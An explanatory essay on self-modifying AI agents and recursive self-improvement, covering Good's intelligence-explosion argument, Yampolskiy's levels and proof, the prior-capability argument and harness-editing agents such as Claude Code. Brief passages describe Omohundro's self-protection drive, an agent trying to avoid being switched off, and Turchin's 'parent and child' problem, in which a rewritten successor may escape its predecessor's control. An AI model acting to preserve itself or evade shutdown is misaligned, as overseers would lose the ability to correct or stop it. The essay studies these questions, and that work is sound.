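# Self-modifying agents and whether a program can create a successor more capable than itself

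## What is a self-modifying agent, and why does it matter whether it can build a better one?

A self-modifying agent is a computer system that pursues goals and can change its own code, its trained parameters, or the software around them. The resulting system is its successor. People have wondered since the early days of computing whether a successor could be more capable than the agent that made it. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities before long, and to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1959 described using a good enough machine to design a better one.

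For decades this was theory. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Yampolskiy knew of no working program that could keep replacing its own methods with better ones. By 2026 AI companies were using agents to write much of their code, including the agents' own code. One of them, Anthropic, warned that each version of its model Claude might soon build the next without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

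If an agent can build a successor more capable than itself, and that successor can do the same, machines could become increasingly more capable than the people who built the first one. Any safeguards those people put in would have to survive a series of redesigns made by machines. If an agent can't build a better successor, nothing it produces will be more capable than it is, and further progress has to come from outside, most obviously from human researchers working at human speed.

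### What an agent is made of

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a useful example because it works on its own code. A user types a request such as "fix the failing tests". According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent might then run the tests to see which ones fail, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. It repeats this loop of gathering information, acting and checking until the task is done or the user interrupts.

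The reasoning in that loop comes from a foundation model, a large neural network trained mostly on text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which a training process adjusts little by little until the network's outputs fit the examples and rewards it receives. Ordinary software, by contrast, consists of source code, text in a programming language that a person (or now a model) can read and edit line by line. A programmer who finds a bug in source code can usually fix it by editing the lines that cause it. A foundation model has no such lines to edit, so changing it in any deep way requires more training.

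A foundation model on its own only produces text. The harness is the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn the model into an agent. Anthropic writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it". The harness gives the model access to files, runs commands for it, asks the user for permission, and feeds each result back so that the model can choose the next step. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, published by Hugging Face, points out that the same model can behave very differently with other prompts, tools or memory. A new harness around an old model can therefore be a real successor.

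A self-modifying agent can change several parts of itself, some more easily than others. The easiest is its memory. Claude Code, for example, keeps notes on a user's corrections and preferences, and the harness loads the start of those notes into every new session. When the agent edits its notes, it changes how it will act in later sessions, though few people would call that rewriting itself.

The next place is the harness, where the agent already does most of the work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*, reports that Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, told a conference in June 2026 that the program was "100% written by Claude Code". Cherny was speaking publicly about his own product, and a person still approves the changes. A second case is reported in much more detail. Claude Code runs on Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code.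 In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. According to Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner thinks it would have taken three engineers about a year. The test for success was Bun's existing suite of more than a million separate checks, not the copies' own judgment, and 19 known errors still got through and needed fixing later.

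Since 17 June 2026, new versions of Claude Code have run on the translated Bun. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, checked his own copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version not yet released to the public. An agent has therefore rebuilt part of the software it runs on and now runs on the new version. Startup on Linux became 10% faster, and by Sumner's account hardly anyone noticed. Sumner had wanted the same program with fewer crashes. An agent can thus modify itself on a very large scale and still have almost exactly the same abilities as before.

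The parameters are the hardest part of the agent to change. Claude Code cannot improve Claude the way it edits a file. A better Claude requires a training run, which takes data, many chips, code to manage them, and a long series of experiments to find out what to train and how. Agents now contribute to most of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, while people still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust. In this loop, Claude writes code and runs experiments, staff direct and review the work, a training run produces a new Claude, and the new Claude works on the same codebase. Yampolskiy calls this kind of mixed arrangement indirect, and calls it direct when the system makes all the changes itself. He doubts that the indirect kind counts as *self*-improvement while the human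 half of the team stays the same.

For the question of capability, it matters little whether an agent rewrites itself or builds a separate replacement, because either way a system has produced one that can do more than it could. Good (1962) raised the possibility that a selfish machine would not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Good also remarked that if several machines communicated closely enough, calling them one machine or many would be a matter of definition. Similarly, after enough rewriting, most of an agent's original code is gone.

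### What "more capable" means

Capability here means what a system can do within a stated budget of time, memory and data. Without that budget, a comparison between an agent and its successor is meaningless.

A ten-line program that tries every possible twelve-character password will eventually open any file protected by one, so without a time limit it can do everything to that file that the best codebreaker can. But a standard keyboard has 95 characters, which allows 95¹² passwords, and at a billion guesses a second the program needs about 17 million years to try them all. Given unlimited time, a simple search program can match every expert on any problem where a machine can recognise a right answer. The differences that people care about reappear when time is limited to, say, a week.

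Comparing systems on the same budget also distinguishes a better system from one that has more resources. At a higher effort setting, Claude Code uses the same model but produces more reasoning before it acts, which costs more and takes longer but often gives better results. The results improve because the budget is larger, while the agent stays the same. Yampolskiy makes a similar distinction. Almost any system does better with more memory or a faster processor, so he doesn't count buying more memory as getting better at self-improvement, but he does count engineering a faster kind of memory as an achievement. A successor that solves the same problems in less time or with less memory is also an improvement.

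*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), the best-known philosophical work on the subject, treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a system that only runs faster is no more intelligent. If capability is measured within a fixed budget of computing steps, however, whether a speedup counts depends on its source. Moving an unchanged program to a faster chip just gives it a larger budget. Finding a method that needs a tenth of the steps makes the program more capable, because it can now finish tasks that used to exceed the budget.

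Whether a successor is more capable also depends on the task. It may write better code than its predecessor but worse prose, in which case neither is simply the more capable. Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that a single measure of intelligence applies to every system, and acknowledges that someone might reject that assumption. For actual systems, it is safer to name the task as well as the budget.

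### Good's argument

The classic case for thinking that machines will build better machines is a few lines long. It comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and runs as follows:

1. Let an ultraintelligent machine be one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
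3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". His full sentence, which Gizmodo reprinted, adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Chalmers and Yampolskiy both omit this condition when they quote him.

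Why would the machine's designs be better than *the machine*, and not just better than other human designs? Chalmers fills in the step, and a little notation makes it easy to follow. Write D(x) for the most capable machine that x is able to design. Let H be the human designers and M the ultraintelligent machine they have built. Since people designed M, it can be no more capable than the best machine they are able to design, so M ≤ D(H). Since M is a better designer than people are, D(M) > D(H). Put the two together:

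D(M) > D(H) ≥ M

So M can design something more capable than M. The logic is valid, but two of the assumptions are questionable. The first is that a better designer can reach a more capable design. M might only reach the same designs sooner and with fewer resources, in which case D(M) equals D(H) and the conclusion no longer follows. The second is that H is an individual. Good compares the machine with any one person, however clever, but large organisations build advanced machines, drawing on centuries of written science. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still be a worse designer than all of them together.

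Good's argument requires people to build something more capable than themselves before the machine designs anything, because M surpasses people by definition. If nothing can create something more capable than itself, then people working alone could never have built an ultraintelligent machine, and the explosion could not start. Good assumes that such creation is possible, first for people and then for every machine in the chain, and gives no separate reason for it.

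Recursive self-improvement has two definitions in this debate. Under the first, a system improves itself in a way that also improves whatever part of it proposes, tests and selects changes. Yampolskiy describes this as a system getting better at getting better. Anthropic uses the phrase for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. A system might meet Anthropic's definition but not the first, if it built its successor unaided but the successor was no better at building the next one. The Bun translation doesn't meet either definition, because people directed it and it left Claude about as good at translating software as before.

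Good thought an intelligence explosion would follow, meaning a rapid rise in machine capability in which each generation designs a better one. This requires recursive self-improvement, but it also requires that the gains not shrink too quickly from one round to the next, because shrinking gains could add up to very little. How quickly they would shrink is a question for growth models.

Building something more capable than oneself seems both commonplace and impossible. People have long built machines that beat them at particular tasks, and those tasks now include parts of AI research. In one Anthropic test, the task is to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Yet there are serious arguments, some of them mathematical, that no program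 can create a successor more capable than itself, because it must already have had whatever it puts into the successor.

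## How do self-protection, adaptation and rewriting one's own code differ?

A computer virus can rewrite itself every time it spreads without getting better at anything. So a program's ability to change its own code is, by itself, weak evidence that it can build a more capable successor. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorts self-changing software into three levels by how deep the changes go.

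### Disguise, adaptation and recursive improvement

Yampolskiy's lowest level is self-modification, in which a program changes how its code looks but not what the code does. For example, it can replace the instruction "double x" with "add x to x", or insert lines that compute a number and discard it, without changing any result. Software companies use these techniques, known as obfuscation, to stop others from working out how their products function. Virus writers use them to evade scanners that recognise known viruses by characteristic strings of bytes. A polymorphic virus encrypts its body with a new key each time it copies itself and varies the short routine that decrypts it, so the copies look different but all do the same damage.

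A disguised virus survives where an undisguised one would not, but later copies are no more capable of hiding than the original. The virus's author wrote the disguising routine, and it works the same way in every copy.

At the middle level, called self-improvement or adaptation, a program gets better at its job while its basic method stays the same. Yampolskiy's main example is the genetic algorithm. It might start with 200 settings for a program that plans delivery routes, score each with a fixed formula called a fitness function, discard the worst, and create new settings by combining and randomly altering the best. After a few hundred rounds the routes may be excellent, but the programmer's rules for scoring, combining and altering the settings haven't changed. Yampolskiy expects such gains to shrink over time because the easy improvements come early.

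The highest level is recursive self-improvement, in which a program can repeatedly replace its whole method with a fundamentally different one. Each new version should also be better than the original at producing further versions.

A program can work on its own code and still fall short of this. A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. An optimising compiler also makes the result faster, for example by moving a calculation out of a loop that would otherwise repeat it. Since the compiler is itself a program, it can compile its own source code. Yampolskiy imagines that the first pass makes the compiler perhaps 20% more efficient, a second pass, using the improved version, adds 3%, and after a few more passes the gain is zero.

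Those figures are a guess, although Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, repeats the 20% as something compilers achieve. The reason for the levelling off is sound, however. The compiler has a fixed list of tricks and always tries all of them, so a faster version finishes sooner but finds nothing new.

The three levels are less separate than they look. Yampolskiy's shorter paper from the same year, *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, concedes that recursive improvement is a kind of improvement and improvement a kind of modification, and treats them as separate classes only for convenience. A more serious problem is that the definition of the top level includes a prediction. Yampolskiy writes that a truly recursive system would escape diminishing returns and make larger improvements over time, so a system that kept getting better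 at improving itself, but in ever smaller steps, would not count. It is cleaner to use the looser definition, which requires only that the part making the changes gets better, and to measure the size of later gains separately.

### Three meanings of self-protection

Obfuscation protects a program by keeping its workings secret, but engineers also use "self-protecting" to mean something different. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), Kephart and Chess, two IBM researchers, proposed computer systems that would run themselves according to an administrator's goals. Each component would have a manager, which is software that monitors the component, analyses what it finds, plans a response and carries it out. Such a system would configure, tune and repair itself. It would also protect itself by defending the whole system against attacks and spreading failures that local repairs had not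 stopped, and by using early warnings to prevent problems.

One of their examples is an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five new modules. Within minutes its tests find wrong results from three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. It then uses its logs to identify the faulty module and sends a report to a human developer. The system has changed its own software twice, both times to keep a working service running. Any new ability in the upgrade came from the developers who wrote it.

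Self-protection concerns an agent's motives. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves unless their designers counteracted the tendency. This tendency is independent of the ability to rewrite code. An agent that can't edit its own program might still try to avoid being switched off, and a polymorphic virus constantly edits its own code without having any motives.

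### Did the improver get better?

Yampolskiy's top level requires a "completely different approach", and it is hard to say when a modern agent has adopted one. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents, offer a formulation that is easier to test. They write one round of improvement as

X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾)

X⁽ᵏ⁾ is version k of the target, the thing being improved. Φ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the feedback on how it performed. I⁽ᵏ⁾ is the improver, which proposes changes, evaluates them and applies the ones it selects. For example, the target might be an agent's standing instructions, and the feedback a log of the tasks the agent failed. The improver might be a model and some scripts that draft three new versions of the instructions, try each on a set of tasks and keep the best as the new instructions.

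In ordinary improvement, the system being improved changes from round to round while the improver stays the same. In recursive improvement, the improver is also one of the targets. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of learning in robots, illustrates the difference with a robot learning to grasp objects. If the robot adjusts its grip after failed attempts, it gets better at grasping. If it also finds that it has had too little practice with objects that slip, changes how it chooses its practice, and keeps that change for later training, it has changed how it learns.

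An altered process may still be a worse one, so the old and new improvers have to compete. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) sets out the comparison in symbols. Let J be a score on some test, L₀ a starting learner, P the old training procedure and P′ the new one. Then P′ is better than P if

J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀))

when both have the same resources. This is a separate question from whether the learner itself now scores higher than before. A system can act better without teaching better.

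Comparing two improvers fairly requires a common starting point. Suppose an improver takes an agent from 50 points to 60, and a revised improver then takes it from 60 to 66. The smaller gain doesn't show that the revised improver is worse, because the last few points on a test are often the hardest to gain. Finding out which is better requires running both from 50, or both from 60. Rising scores from one generation to the next are also weak evidence that the improver itself is getting better, because an unchanged improver can also produce a long series of better agents.

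One published measure, improvement@k, tests a frozen improver by having it produce k candidates from a standard starting agent. The score is the selected candidate's gain on a separate test. Liu and colleagues caution that equal numbers of candidates may take different amounts of resources to produce and check, which matters if capability is relative to a budget. Few systems have undergone a matched comparison of any kind. Of two that the survey describes, one gained 7.2 points with its revised improver and 4.9 with the old one, while the other had nearly the same result with either improver.

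Other surveys draw the line elsewhere. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws it at whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. This criterion is easy to check by reading the code, but changes that make the improver worse also meet it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates "bounded" improvement, measured against a fixed outside test, from "open-ended" improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed outside standard. A system that rewrites its own improver while an outside test stays fixed fits neither description well. This case is the most informative, because an external check, a test whose result doesn't come from the system being improved, would show whether the rewriting had worked.

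### Where the change happens

Changes to an agent's answers, memory, harness and parameters differ in how long they last. When a model corrects a draft answer, the improvement lasts only until the task ends. Some systems adjust a few of their parameters while in use, and Chen and colleagues note that these adjustments typically last for a session. Changes to prompts, memory and other parts of the harness can accumulate indefinitely. Parameter changes from a full training run carry over into every later use of the model.

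Memory is the narrowest of the lasting layers. For instance, the system in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) revises how it handles its memory, while its foundation model and improvement procedure stay fixed. An agent that can edit its harness code has more freedom, since it can change which tools it has, when it checks its work and when it stops. Chen and colleagues regard harness editing as the most concrete form of self-rewriting, because the harness is text the agent can open and inspect.

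Whether a change brings an agent closer to recursive improvement depends on whether it reaches the machinery of improvement, not on how deep a layer it alters. Promptbreeder, for example, improves both the prompts it uses for tasks and the prompts that tell it how to vary them. Changing a few words in the second set changes the improver. A company, by contrast, can retrain billions of parameters with last year's recipe without changing the recipe. For agents that learn by training, *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) lists among the machinery of improvement the code that assigns rewards, the programs that generate practice tasks, the training pipeline and the checks that decide which updates to keep.

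### Isn't all learning self-modification?

Training changes a neural network's parameters, so one could argue that self-modifying AI is nothing special because ordinary machine learning has done this for decades. Turchin partly agrees, noting that definitions of self-improving AI usually exclude learning, although in a neural network learning is much the same as changing the program.

As a point about self-modification, the objection is correct. It does not remove the difference between changing the target and changing the improver. The standard way to train a network is to repeat the update

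w ← w − η∇L(w)

where w stands for the parameters, L(w) measures the network's error, and the gradient ∇L(w) gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. Each step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction, and η sets how far. Training changes w enormously. The update rule and the measure of error stay the same throughout, and in the simplest version so does η.

Turing (1950) addressed an older form of this puzzle, which asks how a learning machine can change its rules if those rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules that change are of a more limited kind, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", while the basic rules stay fixed. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because Congress can pass and repeal laws while the Constitution remains in force. The parallel also extends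 to recursive improvement, since the Constitution includes a procedure for its own amendment.

Turing's point holds for even the most radical self-rewriting agent, because its processor executes the same basic instructions before and after the rewrite. This fixed layer need not limit the agent much, since a general-purpose computer can run any program that its memory and time allow. A fixed layer higher up, such as a compiler's fixed list of optimizations, can stop improvement altogether.

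Foundation models make the distinction harder to draw. If a model writes its own practice problems or proposes edits to its own harness, the same parameters do both the work and part of the improving. Training the model for its ordinary tasks may therefore make it a better improver as a side effect, even though nobody has changed the procedure around it. Checking which parts of the code changed will not reveal this, which is a good reason to prefer Liu and colleagues' comparison to classification by inspection.

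### What is left of the "self"?

If an agent replaces most of its code several times over, it is unclear what has improved *itself*. Yampolskiy suggests avoiding the problem by reading the abbreviation RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement", in which a system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. Identity then depends on the goals rather than the code, but goals can also change. Turchin points out that an agent might have to encode its goal again after a large change in its design. If it made a mistake in doing so, it would have no reason to correct it, because the mistaken version would now be its goal.

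Yampolskiy's conference paper raises the possibility that some code, either the agent's goals or the module that verifies new versions, may have to pass unchanged from one generation to the next, like the stretches of DNA that many related species share. The "self" would then have a definite location, and engineers would have something stable to inspect. However, the verification module is part of the improver, so if it can't recognise some kind of advance and never changes, it will reject that advance in every generation.

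An agent that edits its central code while running may crash, so it is safer to build a new copy and start it separately. Turchin calls the result the "parent and child" problem, because two agents now exist and the old one may be unable to switch off the new one. Whether an agent would accept that risk depends on its motives. None of this affects comparisons of capability, because a rewritten agent and a separate replacement both count as successors. Keeping both versions helps with the comparison, since no one can run the old improver against the new one after deleting it.

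### Five cases

The table applies these distinctions to five kinds of system.

| System | What changes | What stays fixed | Level | Does the improver get better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymorphic virus | The appearance of its code | What the code does, including how it disguises itself | Disguise | No |
| Genetic algorithm | The candidate solutions | The rules for scoring, combining and altering them | Adaptation | No |
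| Model trained on its own outputs | Its parameters | The training recipe and the filter on its outputs | Adaptation, possibly recursive | Only if it now produces better training material |
| Agent editing its harness | Prompts, memory, tools or code | Usually the foundation model and some rules for accepting edits | Adaptation or recursive | Only a matched comparison can tell |
| Model helping to train the next one | The next model's parameters, and often the training code and data | The people in charge and their final say | Recursive if the next model helps more | Possibly, in the part of the work that models do |

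The virus and the genetic algorithm are clear cases, though a small change would move the algorithm to another row. In his 1987 thesis, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber applied genetic programming, which evolves whole programs, to itself, so that it could evolve better methods of evolving programs. Yampolskiy credits Schmidhuber with the first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement, yet says in the same paper that the idea was still purely theoretical. He was probably distinguishing an improver that can be edited from one that keeps getting better.

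Training a model on its own outputs can count as either adaptation or self-rewriting. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers, then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The trained model writes the reasoning for the next round. The training procedure stays the same, but the model producing the training material changes, so the material may get better or worse. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, warns that when a model judges its own outputs, biases that affect both its writing and its judging can reinforce existing errors. Repeated training on generated data can also lead to model collapse, a progressive loss of quality and variety. STaR guards against some of this by checking the model's answers against known answers that the model did not supply.

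For agents that edit their harness, the answer depends on which code they can change. *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) describes a range of systems. RRSI carries its accepted edits and their history forward, but under an outer procedure that never changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can edit their own programs, including the routines they use for editing. Hyperagents also makes the procedure that generates new agents editable. The surveys differ on the Darwin Gödel Machine. The 2026 paper counts it as recursive, while Niu and colleagues point out that such systems may still rely on a fixed procedure for generating and judging changes. Both can be right, because the agent contains only part of the system that improves it.

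A model that helps train the next one is one part of an improver that also includes researchers, chips and a company's accumulated know-how. The whole improver can get better when only one part does, just as a laboratory does better work with a better microscope, though Yampolskiy has doubts about such mixed teams. To measure the effect, one would give two equally good research teams the same starting point and budget, with one using the old model and the other the new one, and compare the successors they train. At full scale, this would mean paying for two complete training runs.

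## Must an agent already have the abilities of the successor it creates?

Comparing a new improver with an old one makes sense only if an agent can produce a successor more capable than itself. The prior-capability argument is that it can't, because an agent able to produce a more capable agent must already be that capable.

### Where the argument comes from

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist known for data-compression software, wrote in 2008 that an agent able to "reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent" would "already be that smart". He gave no proof. The claim appears in *Is there a model for RSI?*, a message to a mailing list about the technological singularity that lists four arguments against recursive self-improvement (RSI), including this one, and four in favour.

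Mahoney asked the list for a working simulation of a world in which agents make themselves more intelligent. He excluded genetic algorithms, because their fitness function comes from outside, and any simulation whose agents receive outside information about how to improve. His claim therefore concerns a closed system, one that receives neither information nor evaluation from outside.

Yampolskiy tried to prove the claim in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015), and restated it informally in almost the same words. The wording probably came from Mahoney's message, which his longer paper from the same year cites for a related argument, that no program can output a program more complex than itself. Complexity in that sense concerns program length, and as McCabe (2008) replied on the list, a billion PCs may not be vastly more complex than one, though they can do far more.

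The idea is much older than 2008, but earlier versions concern people and the machines they build. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Turing thought she lacked evidence that machines could be original, and he didn't take her remark as proof that they can't be.

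Ashby (1956) states a sharper form of the objection in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* before answering it. The critic argues that a device can select only what its designer made it to select, "so it can do no more than he can". This is the prior-capability argument, with a person as the parent and a machine as the successor.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, found the same belief among the general public and rejected it. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy based on past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who wrote it.

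The programmer couldn't play that well, so the argument fails as a claim about every agent, including human programmers. But a program that learns from games against people gets information from them, which breaks Mahoney's rule. The closed system is the harder case, and Yampolskiy's proof would cover it if the proof were valid.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The proof is by contradiction. It concerns a self-improving program, R1, and a problem, X, that is too difficult for it.

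1. R1 cannot solve X.
2. Suppose that R1 modifies its own code and then solves X.
3. R1 made the modification, so the modification was part of R1's process of solving X.
4. R1 could therefore solve X after all, which contradicts the first premise.
5. So R1 can't make any modification that would let it solve X.

Whether this works depends on what "can solve" means. If it means present ability, or what R1's current code can do within a stated budget, there is no contradiction. The old code couldn't solve X within the budget and the new code can, just as someone may be unable to read Greek in January and able to read it in December.

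The proof shows only that if R1 could find the modification, install it and solve X, all within the budget for X, then R1 could already solve X. So if R1 can solve X only after a modification, finding, installing and using that modification must take more than the budget for X, and R1 has to do the extra work at some other time.

Alternatively, "can solve" might refer to eventual ability, meaning whatever the process started by R1 ever achieves, however long it takes and however much code it replaces. The proof is then valid, but the first premise is much stronger because it now means that neither R1 nor any later successor will ever solve X. It follows that no modification by R1 will ever lead to a solution of X, but this rules out no improvement. A program could become a million times faster at everything and still satisfy the conclusion, since whatever it eventually did would count as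 something it could do on the first day.

The proof looks convincing because its first premise seems to be about what the agent can do now, but the contradiction follows only if the premise is about what the agent can eventually do.

In symbols, let S_B(P) be the set of problems that program P, as it stands, solves within B steps each. Let S\*(P) be the set of problems that P, or anything P goes on to build, ever solves. If P builds Q with no outside help, then whatever Q solves, the process that P started has solved. Hence

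S\*(Q) ⊆ S\*(P)

and no successor can add to S\*. Nothing similar follows for S_B. Q may solve many problems within B steps that P cannot.

Turing had already described this kind of mistake in 1950, in reply to people who thought a machine could never surprise anyone. He said they were assuming, as philosophers and mathematicians often do, that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. The rules of chess, for example, determine the best move in every position, but someone who knows the rules may still be unable to find it. Wiener also argued that even if people can understand any machine they build "sooner or later", this may take them generations, and the machine will have acted long before then.

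Mahoney himself ran into the problem with eventual ability. He had written a mathematical model in which a program has a goal if its output would score higher with more running time. In a September 2008 exchange with a list member called Denis, he conceded that under these definitions a program that rewrites itself is no different from an ordinary program with a goal. He then asked how anyone could meaningfully define self-improvement. One answer is to measure capability within a fixed budget.

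Yampolskiy doesn't put much weight on the proof either. He introduces it as an attempt, and in the longer paper he says "the fundamental open problem" of the field is whether any system can intentionally invent a more capable one.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to solve many problems of the same kind, using at most 2³⁰ steps on each. It starts with only a brute-force method, which takes 2⁴⁰ steps per problem. It can also run a one-off search that takes 2⁴⁵ steps and finds a method needing only 2²⁰ steps per problem. The table converts these figures into time on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

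| Item | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for one problem | 2³⁰ | about 1 second |
| One problem by brute force | 2⁴⁰ | about 18 minutes |
| One-off search for a better method | 2⁴⁵ | about 10 hours |
| One problem by the new method | 2²⁰ | about 1 millisecond |

Before it searches for a new method, the parent needs 1,024 times the time budget, so it fails on every problem. It then finds the method through its own search, with no outside input. The successor has this method built in, needs less than a thousandth of the budget, and solves every problem.

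One might object that the parent cheated, since its search used 32,768 times the budget for one problem. But the search is a cost of building the successor, and the agent pays it only once. AI companies make the same kind of bargain when they spend months training a model that then answers questions in seconds. The cost of building does matter for whether the successor was worth it. For n problems, brute force costs n × 2⁴⁰ steps, while searching first costs 2⁴⁵ + n × 2²⁰. The two are equal when

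n = 2⁴⁵ / (2⁴⁰ − 2²⁰) ≈ 32

so the search pays for itself after about 32 problems.

The prior-capability argument is close to the truth for an agent with only one problem to solve. In the ten hours it would take to build the successor, the agent could solve the problem by brute force with more than nine hours to spare. The argument is much less accurate when the agent has many problems to solve. In 2⁴⁶ steps, or about 20 hours, brute force solves 64 problems. An agent that spends the first half of that time searching for a successor and the second half using it solves about 33 million.

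The numbers are invented, and some kinds of problem have no faster method, so the agent would waste its ten hours on them. But the prior-capability argument is a claim about what is impossible, so one consistent case refutes it. Long preparation has also made later work faster in practice. In the seventeenth century, mathematicians spent years calculating tables of logarithms, which let anyone with a copy multiply large numbers by looking up two entries, adding them and looking up the result.

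Yampolskiy supports the proof with a result from complexity theory that seems to count against gains of this kind. Mathematicians have proved that, for certain problems, re-optimising from the solution to a smaller version is as hard as optimising from scratch. One such problem is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Knowing the best route through 50 cities doesn't remove the difficulty of finding the best route through 51.

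This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds. "As hard" here means that both tasks belong to the same class of hard problems, and such classes ignore constant factors, which Yampolskiy warns in the same paper can matter in practice. A method a million times faster at every size, like the one in the example, can leave a problem in the same class. The result also concerns perfect solutions, whereas a salesman who adds the new city where it lengthens the old route least will usually have a decent trip straight away.

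### What is true of a closed system

The argument is right about closed systems with unlimited time and memory. If a system receives no information from outside and uses no random numbers, its code already determines everything its successor will ever do, so the successor adds nothing in principle.

A general-purpose parent could even do the successor's work without building it, by simulating it step by step. Turing used this fact against Lovelace's objection. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, it could have mimicked any machine that could think for itself.

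Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, draws the same distinction between what a machine can ultimately do and how fast it does it. For computers that can imitate one another, a difference in speed implies no difference in ultimate function. Yet Hall imagines an AI that reads an average book in one second with full comprehension, and admits that it is hard not to consider it strictly more powerful than a person. A 1950s computer with endless tape and the largest data centre in the world are also equivalent in ultimate function, so this equivalence is of very little use in determining which machines can build better ones.

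Yampolskiy offers another reason to expect a limit. He suggests that if intelligence is a resource, a system can't produce more of it, for the same reason that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine.

Ashby had addressed this analogy almost sixty years earlier. Medieval engineers, he wrote, must often have said that no machine could give out more work than a person put in, so no machine could amplify a person's power. Yet a stoker with a shovel can keep a whole factory running. The stoker's muscles only lift coal into the furnace, and the burning coal drives the wheels. Energy is conserved at both stages, but the stoker controls far more power than a human body can supply.

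Ashby regarded intelligence as the power to select well, and he thought it could be amplified in the same way. Someone who decides to ring one plumber, Green, instead of another, Brown, makes one bit of selection. That decision leads a secretary to find Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

Like the energy from coal, the gain in the worked example came from using a resource, in this case the 2⁴⁵ steps of computing it took to get the better method. The analogy otherwise fails, because burning coal uses it up, while the agent can use the new method as often as it likes and copy it with very little computing. A conservation law needs a measurable quantity that stays the same, and Yampolskiy doesn't name one for intelligence.

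Ashby's secretary, however, is not a closed system. Other people compiled the directory, and most of the 15.6 bits depend on their work. An editor's introduction to Ashby's papers accepts that a machine can show more design than its designer put into it if it can use information from its own experience, and that its true designer is then the explicit designer together with the environment. Once a system can learn from its surroundings, S\*(P) no longer depends on P alone, and even the claim about unlimited time no longer follows.

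### Producing a better agent and recognising one

Mahoney's sentence also contains a claim about testing. An agent that changes its code at random might produce a better successor by luck and never notice. To produce better successors reliably, it must be able to tell them from worse ones, and perhaps only an agent already as good as the successor can judge it.

Five days after his first message, Mahoney considered tests that are hard to pass but easy to mark. For example, multiplying two 1,000-digit primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard. He wasn't satisfied, because nobody has proved that problems with easily checked answers are ever hard. They seem hard only because many people have tried and failed to solve them. He concluded that choosing a set of hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

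An agent can find out whether a successor is better than itself without using problems that are provably hard for everyone. It only needs problems that it can't solve within its own budget, and it can find those by trying. In the worked example, it can also run brute force on a few problems, at 18 minutes each, and compare the answers with those of the new method. Abilities such as scientific judgement can't be checked this way, and Yampolskiy regards testing intelligence above one's own level as an unsolved problem. But the difficulty is in checking, and an agent can check some work that it could not have done in the time allowed.

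### The bootstrap fallacy

A argument related to the prior-capability argument rests more on experience than on logic. According to Hall, many AI researchers and cognitive scientists accept a dictum he calls the "bootstrap fallacy", which holds that the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit is a mistake. For decades, researchers built learning systems that were supposed to keep improving, and every one "ran out of steam" at a disappointingly low level.

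The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, listed self-improvement as one of seven topics. Hall describes two kinds of failure in the half-century that followed. Some systems learned from experience, but only within an area their builders had defined in advance. Others were general but gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them.

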